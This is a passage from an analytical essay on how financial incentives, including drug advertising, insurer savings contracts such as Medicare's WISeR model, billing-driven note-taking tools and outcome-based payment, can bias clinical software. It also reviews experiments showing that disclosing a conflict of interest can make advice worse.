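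The argument from transparency weakens the defence of advertising in clinical software, because an advertisement shown beside one doctor's question about one patient may be visible only to that doctor. That makes it more like a salesperson's visit than a journal advertisement. It is also better timed for the seller, since a salesperson has to hope that the doctor will remember the drug when a suitable patient turns up. The rules on balance apply to the advertisement as the company wrote it, but a model that works the advertisement's claims into an answer may include the benefits and omit the risks.

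### What separation protects

The defence rests mostly on keeping advertisements and answers separate. If a company really does this, it deserves credit, because it rules out what happened in Omar's experiment. The owner, or an outsider with access, could check the claim by running the same case many times with the advertisement and many times without it. By the formula for trial size used earlier for defaults, about 230 runs of each kind would reliably detect a shift as large as the one in the experiment. Detecting a shift of one percentage point would take about 36,000 of each, which would still require little computing.

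The result would apply only to the text of the answer, but the doctor makes her decision after seeing the whole screen, including the advertisement. If an unbiased answer lists four acceptable drugs beside a bright picture of one of them, doctors may prescribe that one more often. The advertiser expects them to, since labelled advertisements would be a waste of money if doctors ignored them.

Even when advertisements are kept separate from answers on the screen, advertising income can still influence which assistant a company chooses to release. Suppose a developer has two equally accurate versions of an assistant. When asked about mildly raised blood pressure, one opens with drug treatment in 60% of its answers and the other in 40%. The remaining answers open with home readings or a change of habits. If drug companies pay only for space beside answers that open with drugs, the first version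 has 50% more space to sell. A manager who compares the two by income will choose the first. Neither version has been given advertisements to process, every advertisement is labelled, and the company can truthfully say that no sponsor influenced any answer.

To prevent this, the company would have to keep income figures away from the people who choose which version to release. Newspapers do something similar when they stop sales staff from assigning stories. The opioid alert had no such barrier. Practice Fusion's sales staff helped write it after an employee had warned, in April 2014, that letting sponsors' money influence clinical decisions had legal implications that displaying a banner ad did not.

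### Free access

Free access is the best argument for advertising. A clinic with no budget for software may have to choose between a sponsored tool and none, and the sponsored tool can easily be better for its patients. In the invented example of a small outside interest, the slant made decisions worse by about 0.006 per patient on average. If a free assistant with that slant otherwise improved decisions by 0.02 per patient compared with having no assistant, patients would still be better off by 0.014 on average.

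The comparison changes when somebody could pay for the tool. The opioid maker's $959,700 came to about ten dollars for each of the 97,000 clinicians the alert had reached by the end of November 2016. Practice Fusion had other sponsors and other costs, and could not have stayed in business on ten dollars per clinician. But a doctor who learned what the alert was for would surely have paid ten dollars not to have it. Advertising looks cheap to the user partly because most of the harm falls on someone else, in this case the patients who got opioids they should not have had.

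Chatbot advertisements are seen mostly by users who pay little or nothing. Some of these users probably can't afford to see a doctor either, so they have nobody to correct a slanted answer. OpenAI's rule against advertisements near health topics would protect them if the company applied it broadly, to questions about low-salt recipes as well as blood pressure readings. The company would then have to give up advertising on some of the questions for which advertisers would pay the most.

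## Savings, billing and throughput as objectives

A drug maker that sponsors clinical software wants doctors to prescribe more. An insurer usually gains when they prescribe less, and a hospital can gain either way, depending on how insurers pay it. Insurers and hospitals do not have to buy influence from a software company, because they choose much of the software themselves and can adjust it to serve their own finances.

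### A forecast used as a limit

Older Americans often go from hospital to a nursing facility to regain strength after a stroke or a broken hip. Many are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the federal insurance for older and disabled people. The insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and decides how many days in the facility to cover, so it saves money on every day it refuses.

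nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates how long she will need this care. The estimate can help her family prepare the house. It becomes a savings tool if the insurer's staff treat the predicted day as the last one they will pay for. Suppose half of the patients like her are ready to go home by day 17 and half need longer. If the insurer stops paying for all of them on day 17, half lose their coverage too soon, even though no single number could have predicted their stays much better.

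The training data could add another bias. Some earlier patients may have gone home when they did because their insurer had stopped paying. A program trained on the length of their stays would learn partly from past refusals to pay, much as the care management algorithm learned from past spending instead of need.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used nH Predict to override doctors and end payments early. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith go ahead. The judge decided only which claims the law allows, not whether the tool was inaccurate or had deprived anyone of care.

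The most quoted figure about such tools is also an allegation. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a suit against an unnamed Medicare Advantage insurer, in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if that is true, it isn't the error rate for all denials, because patients and doctors appeal only 11.5% of denials across Medicare Advantage, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). If nine in ten of those appeals rightly succeed and nobody examines the denials that weren't appealed, the share of all denials that are wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to about 99%.

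Official investigations provide stronger evidence. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that predictive software could increase automatic denials of expensive care after a hospital stay. Its data suggested that insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain", as quoted by Mondaq. In June 2026 the health department's inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% of those for long-term care hospitals. Of the skilled nursing care denials that patients contested, 95% were overturned. Neither investigation shows how many denials began with an algorithm.

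### A share of what Medicare doesn't spend

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required advance approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year test of advance approval, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI and human reviewers to check requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which are bandage-like products for wounds. A clinic may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

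The companies earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each refused request, which amounts to

$$\text{payment} = B \times (1-d) \times 0.25 \times q.$$

$B$ is what Medicare typically spends when it approves that service in that area. The discount $d$ is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier $q$ is 1, 0.95 or 0.90, depending on the company's score. If $B$ is $2,000 and $d$ is 5%, a company with the top score earns $475 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

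CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. The clinic can resubmit a request as often as it likes, but the company pays for each review and can earn only one payment per patient and service. It loses that payment if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal, or if the clinic resubmits within 120 days and gets approval. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme. Clinics that submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90% of them approved become exempt from review.

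These rules make careless refusals less profitable, but the financial penalties look weak. The worst quality score reduces the $475 payment to $427.50, and a company could recover the difference by refusing 11% more requests. If a refusal is overturned on appeal, the company loses the payment but isn't fined, and a wrong refusal that nobody contests earns as much as a correct one. The threat of removal from the programme may do more than the payment formula to keep companies careful.

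According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026), the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews whichever way they decide. CMS has given each WISeR company the job of applying Medicare's rules impartially, but pays it for only one of the two possible decisions. The company doesn't give patients medical advice and hasn't promised them loyalty, but it still has a conflict of interest under Rodwin's definition, which covers an obligation to perform a role as well as one to serve a person.

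Human review doesn't fully remove the conflict, since critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect busy reviewers to defer to the AI. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, the Texas company, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Even if that is true, the software may still have a large influence on denials. If a company raises the score a request needs for automatic approval, more requests go to human reviewers, who can refuse them. The newsletter, which campaigns against insurers' practices, also cites an official estimate that about 62% of Texas requests succeeded on the first attempt.

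### The first six months

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other reviewed services fell 19.5%. TechTarget adds that services not under review showed no significant change, which makes it likely that WISeR caused the drop. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

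Some of it may only have been late. In a Washington survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that had once taken about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. If a new queue adds four weeks to every procedure, then about four weeks' worth of procedures move out of a 26-week study period, and the count falls by

$$\frac{4}{26}\approx 15\%$$

without a single refusal. Later data should show whether the procedures came back. For someone who has an injection every quarter, though, a month's delay each time also means fewer injections a year. One such patient is Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection under the new rules.

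The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. In letters among these records, CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It asked the Washington company about its denial patterns and threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio company, whose portal had missed two opening dates. Hanson observes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Two of the companies replied that the faults came from a rushed start and that they had largely fixed them.

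WISeR was still running in November 2026, though its future was uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that was due to expire on 11 December.

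### Notes that raise the bill

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. American doctors charge more for a complicated visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the charge. Medicare Advantage also pays insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. A tool that writes a fuller note can therefore increase doctors' and insurers' income even when the consultation is the same.

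Suppose the woman with a blood pressure of 148 over 92 talks with her doctor about the reading, her knee pain and the risk of combining ibuprofen with the new tablet. A tired doctor might type "BP up, start amlodipine" and charge for a simple visit. An AI draft of the note records all three topics and supports a higher charge. If the doctor did deal with all three, the higher charge is accurate and the charge for a simple visit was too low. But a tool could also suggest "chronic kidney disease" based on one borderline blood test. She might then pay more for the visit, worry about her kidneys, and have a doubtful diagnosis on her record that other software processes as if it were confirmed.

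Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported in 2025 that its doctors billed for more work and recorded more chronic conditions per visit after adopting one of these tools. The increase could reflect better records or inflated ones. To find out which, independent coders could listen to a random sample of recordings and decide what billing each visit justified, without seeing the AI notes. If the bills based on those notes match the coders' decisions, the tool has corrected undercharging, but if they are higher, it has inflated them.

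The counterfactual test applies to the tool's reminders. A vendor could design the tool to remind doctors of anything they forgot to ask about, such as a patient's fear of side effects. If it mainly reminds them of conditions that raise the payment, and the reminders would change if the price list changed, billing is part of its objective.

### Predicting an empty bed

Hospitals also use software to predict who will be ready to leave in the next day or two and how many beds will be free. Much of this helps patients. If staff know on Monday that a man can probably leave on Wednesday, they can order his medicines and arrange a lift, and he doesn't spend Wednesday night in hospital waiting for paperwork.

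The same prediction can influence the decision it is supposed to forecast. Traditional Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an admission, based on the diagnosis, so an extra day adds cost but no revenue. In a hypothetical case, another night would cost the hospital $2,000, and sending the patient home today would raise his chance of an emergency return by two percentage points. If a return costs the hospital $15,000, the added risk costs it $300 on average, so discharging him today saves it an average of $1,700. This calculation leaves out the risk to his health. A hospital paid by the day would instead have an incentive to keep him longer than he needs.

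Training data can introduce pressure to discharge patients early even if no manager wants it. A model that predicts discharge dates is trained on when doctors sent past patients home, and they may have sent some home early because the ward was crowded. A prediction that a patient is "likely to leave today" would then partly reflect that crowding, but a doctor who sees it may take it as a medical opinion.

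A freed bed may also go to someone who has spent the night on a trolley in the emergency department, in which case the objective serves another patient as well as the budget. One test of which matters more is whether the software favours discharge as strongly when beds are empty and nobody is waiting. Hospitals could reduce the pressure on doctors by showing the prediction to the staff who arrange transport and medicines, and withholding it from the doctor until she has decided that the patient is fit to go.

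### Learning a clinic's payment rules from its doctors

In the cases so far, somebody could have noticed the financial target. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how financial incentives can influence a system even when its developers only wanted it to learn from doctors. When a doctor overrides a recommendation, her choice shows which option she prefers for that patient. A developer can train on thousands of these overrides, much as chatbot developers train on ratings. But doctors' choices depend partly on how their clinics earn money, so a system that imitates those choices can also reproduce the influence of those incentives.

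The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure who sees a primary care clinician. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist.

Under fee-for-service, where insurers pay for each visit and procedure, the referral generates billable visits and spares the clinician a possible complaint, and nobody loses money while the patient waits for the drug. If most clinicians in such a system refer, the software learns that referral is the better answer and begins to recommend it, even though no one has entered a price or a sales target.

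Under outcome-based payment, the organisation earns more if the patient reaches a health goal soon, so it has a financial incentive to follow the recommendation. A clinician who still refers the patient must have another reason. Singh and colleagues think it is often a lack of skill or confidence. In their example, a nurse practitioner two years out of training accepts the evidence for the drug but has never started a patient on it. Another clinician accepts the recommendation only because she accepts 95% of the software's suggestions, so her agreement is almost no evidence that the drug is right.

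The framework therefore treats a preference as depending on the patient's state $s$, the payment contract and organisation $c$, and the clinician's capability $\kappa$ for that kind of decision. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is

$$P(a' \succ r \mid s,c,\kappa)=\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa.$$

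$R$ is the value of an action, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two values into a probability. The weight $\beta$ makes the system learn more from capable clinicians. A second model estimates each clinician's capability from how well the current values of $R$ predict her choices, and training alternates between the two models.

Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient because they don't feel able to start the drug, and the other 15 prescribe it. A system that counts them equally learns to recommend referral. A correction is to weight each choice by $\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa$, with $\kappa$ at 0.2 for the 35 and 0.9 for the 15. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\beta_1=1$, referral gets $35\times0.3=10.5$ and the drug gets $15\times1.0=15$, so the system recommends the drug. With $\beta_0=0.5$, referral gets $35\times0.7=24.5$ and the drug gets $15\times1.4=21$, so the system recommends referral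 again, and the correction works only if someone chooses the weights well.

Conditioning on $c$ should let the system learn that a referral came from the payment rules, but it doesn't determine how the system uses that knowledge. In the framework, an action's value can depend on the contract, and the software displays the action with the highest value for the given patient and contract. It could therefore recommend the drug in one clinic and a referral in the next for identical patients, which fails the counterfactual test by design. A therapeutic version would estimate the effect of payment, remove it, and give both patients the same advice. Singh and colleagues seem to want this, since they write that the model should learn which action is clinically correct, but their equations allow either use.

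Removing the effect is also hard in practice. A system used in a single organisation has data for only one value of $c$, so it can't separate the effects of payment from those of medicine at all. Even with data from several organisations, the separation is incomplete, because clinicians who have worked for years under one kind of contract acquire the skills and habits it rewards.

Outcome-based payment creates its own incentives. Singh and colleagues warn of an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The software learns from them and stops suggesting referrals. Clinicians can't override a suggestion that never appears, so the mistake produces no data that could correct it. Overrides are rare, the model looks accurate, and the few patients who needed a specialist get worse without anyone linking this to the missing suggestion. The proposed remedy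 is to occasionally bring back low-ranked recommendations, compare the system with guidelines, and track what it has stopped recommending.

Medicare's ACCESS payment model has been cited as the clearest example of good incentives. It pays if a patient reaches a threshold, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. This gives the software a clear outcome to learn from, but it also makes a patient just above the threshold worth more financially than one far above it. A woman with a systolic pressure of 148 would probably need only one tablet to qualify for the payment. A man whose pressure fell from 190 to 155 might not qualify, even though his health would benefit more.

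*Learning from Disagreement* presents a framework but reports no test of it. Its authors work at a company, Altitude, and developed the framework during a single deployment under outcome-based contracts. Validation is still under way, and the paper's clinician numbers are illustrative. The central mechanism is convincing even without a trial, because any system that learns from choices will learn whatever shaped them, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is or that the proposed correction works.

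### Waste, error and who pays for each

Cutting waste can be good for the patient. A spinal injection carries some risk of infection or bleeding, and a patient who gains nothing from it bears that risk for no reason. Fee-for-service payment encourages such care, and some of the spending is hard to defend. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, as AcademyHealth reports, while Medicare Advantage plans, which reviewed requests, spent about 93% less on similar patients. Budgets are also limited, so money spent on useless wound products can't pay for nurses.

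Good evidence shows that advance approval can save money when it has a narrow target. One study compared low-income Medicare members who had been assigned to drug plans at random. Members whose plan restricted a drug were 26.8% less likely to fill a prescription for it, and the restrictions saved about $96 per person a year while costing the insurer about $10 in paperwork. When Medicare began requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, spending on them fell by 77%, and researchers detected no worsening in the health measures they followed. AcademyHealth notes that both programmes targeted known overuse where cheap substitutes existed, and thinks they don't justify reviewing thousands of different services.

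The strongest reason for distrust is that the payer keeps the savings while somebody else suffers the mistakes. Suppose that refusing a needed treatment does nine times as much harm as refusing a useless one does good. By the same arithmetic as for an alert's threshold, a payer that bore all of the harm would refuse only patients with less than a 10% chance of needing the treatment. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, through appeals, lost customers and later hospital bills, the threshold rises to

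$$\frac{1}{1+0.1\times9}\approx53\%.$$

It would then refuse treatment to people with an even chance of needing it, and software tuned to its costs would apply that threshold to every request.

Insurers' approval requirements can harm patients. One analysis covered Medicare patients who were already stable on cancer tablets when their plan began requiring approval for the drug. On average, they got their next refill about 10 days later than similar patients, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high.

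Appeals make insurers pay for only some of the care they wrongly deny. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and denied 7.7%, or about 4.1 million. Based on AcademyHealth's figures for appeals and their success, about 380,000 of those denials were reversed. In an earlier sample, the inspector general found that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held, about 530,000 of the 2024 denials were wrong, and at least 150,000 of those stood. These numbers exclude people for whom no request was made. AcademyHealth considers them the largest group, because doctors who expect a refusal often don't submit a request.

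So a savings objective seems most defensible when it targets a treatment known to be overused, and when whoever decides loses as much from a wrong refusal as from a wrong approval. CMS could bring WISeR closer to this by paying the same fee for every correct decision, whether approval or refusal. The programme would still save money if the reviewed services are as wasteful as CMS believes.

### When the target and the patient part

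*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a definition of the doctor-patient relationship as fiduciary, in which the doctor agrees, among other things, to explain treatment options, obtain informed consent and provide the highest standard of care. An employer can decide what it will pay for and which drug it stocks, but those decisions don't change what the doctor has agreed to with her patient.

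A doctor faces no conflict when a target matches the patient's need, as when she prescribes the cheaper of two equally good tablets. When they differ, she should recommend what the patient needs. If the payer refuses it, she should tell the patient that the refusal is about coverage and help contest it. If the software marks a man as ready to leave and she thinks he needs another night, she should keep him in the hospital. If the note-taking tool suggests a diagnosis she didn't make, she should delete it. A nurse practitioner who isn't confident about starting the heart drug should ask a colleague that day, because a referral that protects the clinician can leave the patient untreated for weeks.

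The doctor's own income can bias her in favor of treatment. A pain specialist who earns a fee for each injection has a financial reason to think that refusing one under WISeR was wrong, though she may sincerely believe it. She owes it to the patient to scrutinize her own recommendation as closely as she would like to scrutinize the company's.

Following this standard takes time that employers control. In an American Medical Association survey, doctors reported 39 approval requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours. The association campaigns against these requirements, so the true burden may be lower. Appeals add to the work and usually earn the clinic nothing extra. A hospital that expects its doctors to put patients first but ranks them by discharges before noon leaves them to handle the conflict in their own evenings, possibly at the risk of their jobs. It could instead set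 aside paid hours for appeals and exclude overrides made for a patient's sake from doctors' performance figures.

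## Disclosure, consent, separation and audit

A doctor can't correct for a bias she doesn't know about, so the usual first remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Disclosure is also easy for advisers. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) points out that it lets them carry on as before and may free them from guilt or liability if the advice turns out badly. The other remedies are to ask for the patient's consent, to separate the advice from the money, and to let someone check whether money has influenced the advice.

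### Disclosure can make advice worse

Someone who learns of a conflict of interest has to guess how much it has changed the advice, then correct by the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can do this. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

The 147 participants were students. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed too high. In one condition, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the incentive for high guesses.

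| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

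Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice slightly more, but not enough to compensate, and their individual guesses were further from the truth. The increase in error was statistically significant, while the fall in earnings just missed significance. The average guess under disclosure was still very close to the jars' average value of $18.16, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars.

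A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with Pittsburgh houses, whose prices people estimated more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when it was not disclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less with disclosure.

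One explanation is that some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice after a disclosure, although a smaller group in a follow-up study held back in case the exaggeration became obvious. Another is that disclosure may ease the adviser's conscience, since the other person has been warned. Participants in another study judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

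A product team that has added "may contain sponsored recommendations" to the screen might feel less guilty about giving the sponsor more weight in the software's objective. This is a guess based on experiments on students, though it would be surprising if the effect occurred only in the laboratory.

### Disclosure can make people comply

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less but followed it more when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. They recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Choosers picked one of two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes, after hearing from an adviser. Most advisers won something only if the chooser picked the worse lottery. When the adviser recommended the worse lottery, 81% of choosers took it if the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% if the adviser did not.

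The form in front of them listed the prizes for both lotteries, so ignorance can't explain this. Refusing would have deprived the adviser of a prize and hinted that the adviser was dishonest. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people worry about giving this hint whether the conflict is big or small and whether disclosure is voluntary or required by law.

According to Sah, compliance in later versions of the lottery experiment was 84% when the adviser revealed the conflict and 52% when an outsider did. Compliance fell from 88% to 50% when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

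A patient may well worry about her doctor's feelings, though she probably wouldn't worry about the income of a chatbot's owner if she were using the chatbot alone. If her doctor mentions that the company behind his software takes money from the maker of the pill he has just recommended, turning down the pill could look like a criticism of him. Disclosing the payments in a letter from the hospital before the visit would put less pressure on her.

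Disclosure can also act as a recommendation. Sah and her colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which men learned that they had early prostate cancer, which surgery and radiation treat about equally well. When surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery, 71% of their patients had it, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. Those surgeons may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the surgeon. Among men who heard the admission of bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not. The men seem to have taken the admission as a sign of expertise.

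The experiment that most closely resembles chatbot use tested a blog post that praised a flat-hunting website. A bold line saying that the website had paid the blogger made the post more persuasive, and fewer than half of the readers who saw the line could recall it. A small "sponsored" label on a chatbot's long, helpful answer about blood pressure might also be forgotten or make the answer more persuasive.

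Disclosure sometimes has little effect on patients. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues tested letters telling Cleveland Clinic patients about their doctor's ties to industry, if these were worth at least $20,000. As laboratory research had advised, the letters came from the hospital and arrived before the appointment. Among some 1,900 patients, the letters increased knowledge of the ties but did not measurably change trust or missed appointments. Of those who remembered the letter, 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

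### When disclosure helps

Other experiments have found benefits from disclosure. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* cites a 2012 study in which patients were less likely to take a drug if the doctor had recently received a gift. Disclosure should have that effect if the drug was a poor choice, but some of those patients may have needed it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Such experiments differ from a close call between two blood pressure drugs, where nobody is lying.

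A second opinion can help people act on a disclosed conflict of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight if they also had advice from someone without a conflict. This happened only when both opinions arrived together, each adviser's interests were disclosed, and the conflicted advice was plainly biased. Software could meet the first two conditions by showing an independent system's answer beside the sponsored one and disclosing the interests behind each, but in a close call the sponsored answer wouldn't be plainly biased.

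Disclosure may do more good by changing the behaviour of the people who must disclose. Sah reports that advisers sometimes turn down a conflict of interest so that they can declare none, provided they know about the duty to disclose when deciding whether to accept the money. Disclosure also improved advice where professional norms put the client first, and worsened it where the norms favoured profit. On that evidence, a disclosure rule should work better for a hospital committee choosing which drugs to put on its formulary than for a team selling advertisements.

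Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But competition only works as a safeguard if clients can tell good advice from bad, and a patient who takes a slightly worse pill for ten years may never find out that there was a better one.

### Labels for a system's values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* proposes a more informative kind of disclosure called a Values In the Model label. Developers would state whether they had trained or instructed the system to take a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital paid for each service. Testers would run the system on a library of cases in which values conflict, such as a patient who wants a treatment that will probably fail. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases, and the label would show which group's majority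 answer the system tends to match.

The label has advantages over a line about funding. Part of it comes from tests, so that part doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, and doctors could use it to see which way a system leans. For example, it might show that the system orders a scan in 75% of close calls, when a panel of patients would want a scan in 50% of them.

She would still not know which scans were unnecessary. Knowing the direction may not help much either. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warnings that somebody had chosen the figure to raise or lower their answers did not significantly change how much it influenced them.

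A match with insurers' answers doesn't prove that an insurer's money shaped the system, since insurers are sometimes right that a scan is useless. If a hospital rewrites the system prompt after the test, the label describes software the hospital no longer uses. Developers could also train on the published cases, so the proposal calls for new ones regularly. In March 2026, Basu noted that no empirical data yet existed to fill in such labels.

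### Telling patients that a doctor uses AI

Many ethicists think doctors must tell patients when they use machine learning. Hatherley disagrees, at least for locked systems that support a doctor's decision.

One argument for telling patients about the use of AI systems is that the systems carry risks, such as failing in a new hospital or serving some ethnic groups worse. Hatherley answers that a tool with such serious risks should have a narrower role or none, and that announcing the risks to patients shifts responsibility onto them from the hospitals, developers and regulators who could have reduced those risks. He also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to announce their own unconscious biases.

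Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. A patient can't refuse AI on those grounds unless she knows it is being used. Hatherley replies that people have equally rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but that patients have no right to refuse it. He also fears that hospitals would treat disclosure as proof that they had done their duty.

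Hatherley is persuasive about the bare statement "I used AI", which gives a patient nothing to act on. That leaves the question of whether a doctor who *knows* that a program takes the hospital's budget into account must say so. His reasoning suggests that the hospital should repair the program, and that seems right for a sponsor's slant. It doesn't work for an objective that society has good reason to keep, such as an antibiotic threshold that protects other people from resistant infections. A doctor who presents the narrower drug as simply the best one for her patient misleads him. She should tell him the reason for the choice, as she should if the threshold came from a printed guideline.

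### What a patient could refuse

A patient can meaningfully agree to a non-therapeutic objective if she knows who gains from it, which way it might shift the advice, and roughly how far. Her refusal is meaningful if it changes the advice and she can still receive the care.

Exploration by a learning system can meet these conditions. If a patient refuses to take part, the system can give her the treatment with the better record so far. Her insurer, however, will apply its coverage rules whether or not she consents. But she can still ask what her doctor would recommend if the insurer paid for everything, which keeps the medical advice separate from the payment decision.

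Consent protects patients least when the objective is engagement. The man who asked about his twitching eyelid every evening would happily have agreed to the answers that kept him asking. Consent protects patients somewhat more when the objective is advertising income, but still only partly. A patient could pay for a version without advertisements if the company sells one, but many users of free versions can't afford to, and advertising income may have influenced the model behind both versions.

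Refusing all AI is usually too broad a remedy. In the earlier invented example of a free assistant with a sponsor's slant, a patient who refused the assistant would lose 0.014 on average, while one who could refuse only the slant would gain 0.006. She needs a way to switch off the outside interest and keep the software. A hospital could offer that if the interest entered through a prompt or a threshold, but if it entered through training, someone would have to train another model.

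Who asks for a patient's consent also matters. In one of Sah's experiments, people imagined having arthritis and heard a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial. When he added that he would get a referral fee, they trusted his advice less but felt more uneasy about rejecting it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that patients should be able to decide about a trial at home, after time to think. Patients should have the same opportunity before being treated with an AI system that experiments on patients, and someone other than the treating doctor should ask for their consent.

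### Removing the conflict from an advertising-funded assistant

Lange's rule is that fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest, neutralise it so that it can't affect their judgement, or stop the conflicted activity. A company that offered doctors a free assistant and earned its money from drug advertisements would have such a conflict.

A company that funds a clinical AI tool with drug advertising would have to give up the drug companies' money to eliminate the conflict. American regulators similarly made accounting firms separate auditing from consulting after the scandals of the early 2000s. But other sources of money can create other conflicts. Subscription fees reward the company for keeping subscribers, and a hospital that pays for the tool may want cheaper prescriptions. Selling the advertising space to companies with no interest in the clinical decision would solve part of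 the problem, though the company would still want doctors to keep coming back. Car makers, for example, also pay to reach doctors, but they gain nothing when a doctor prescribes one drug rather than another.

The company could neutralise the conflict by keeping the money but preventing it from influencing the advice. Lange recommends separating the staff responsible for commercial metrics from those who design what users receive, having independent reviewers examine training and evaluation, recording the basis of each decision that affects users, and making identifiable people accountable for those decisions. If the company released the version that begins more answers with a drug, a reviewer could read the recorded reasons for that choice.

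Advertising looks easier to separate from the advice than engagement does, since a company can leave advertising income out of the reward. But its staff will still know who pays their salaries, and the chief executive will see both sets of figures however the company is organised. Lange bases these measures on the practice of trustees and other professionals, so there is no evidence here of how well they would work inside an AI company.

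If neither approach works, the activity has to stop. The company could take that to mean it should stop answering questions about treatment, which would hurt clinics that have no other tool, or stop selling advertisements beside those answers, which would reduce its income. The second reading fits the duty of loyalty better, because that duty exists to protect the person who relies on the advice.

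### A paired audit

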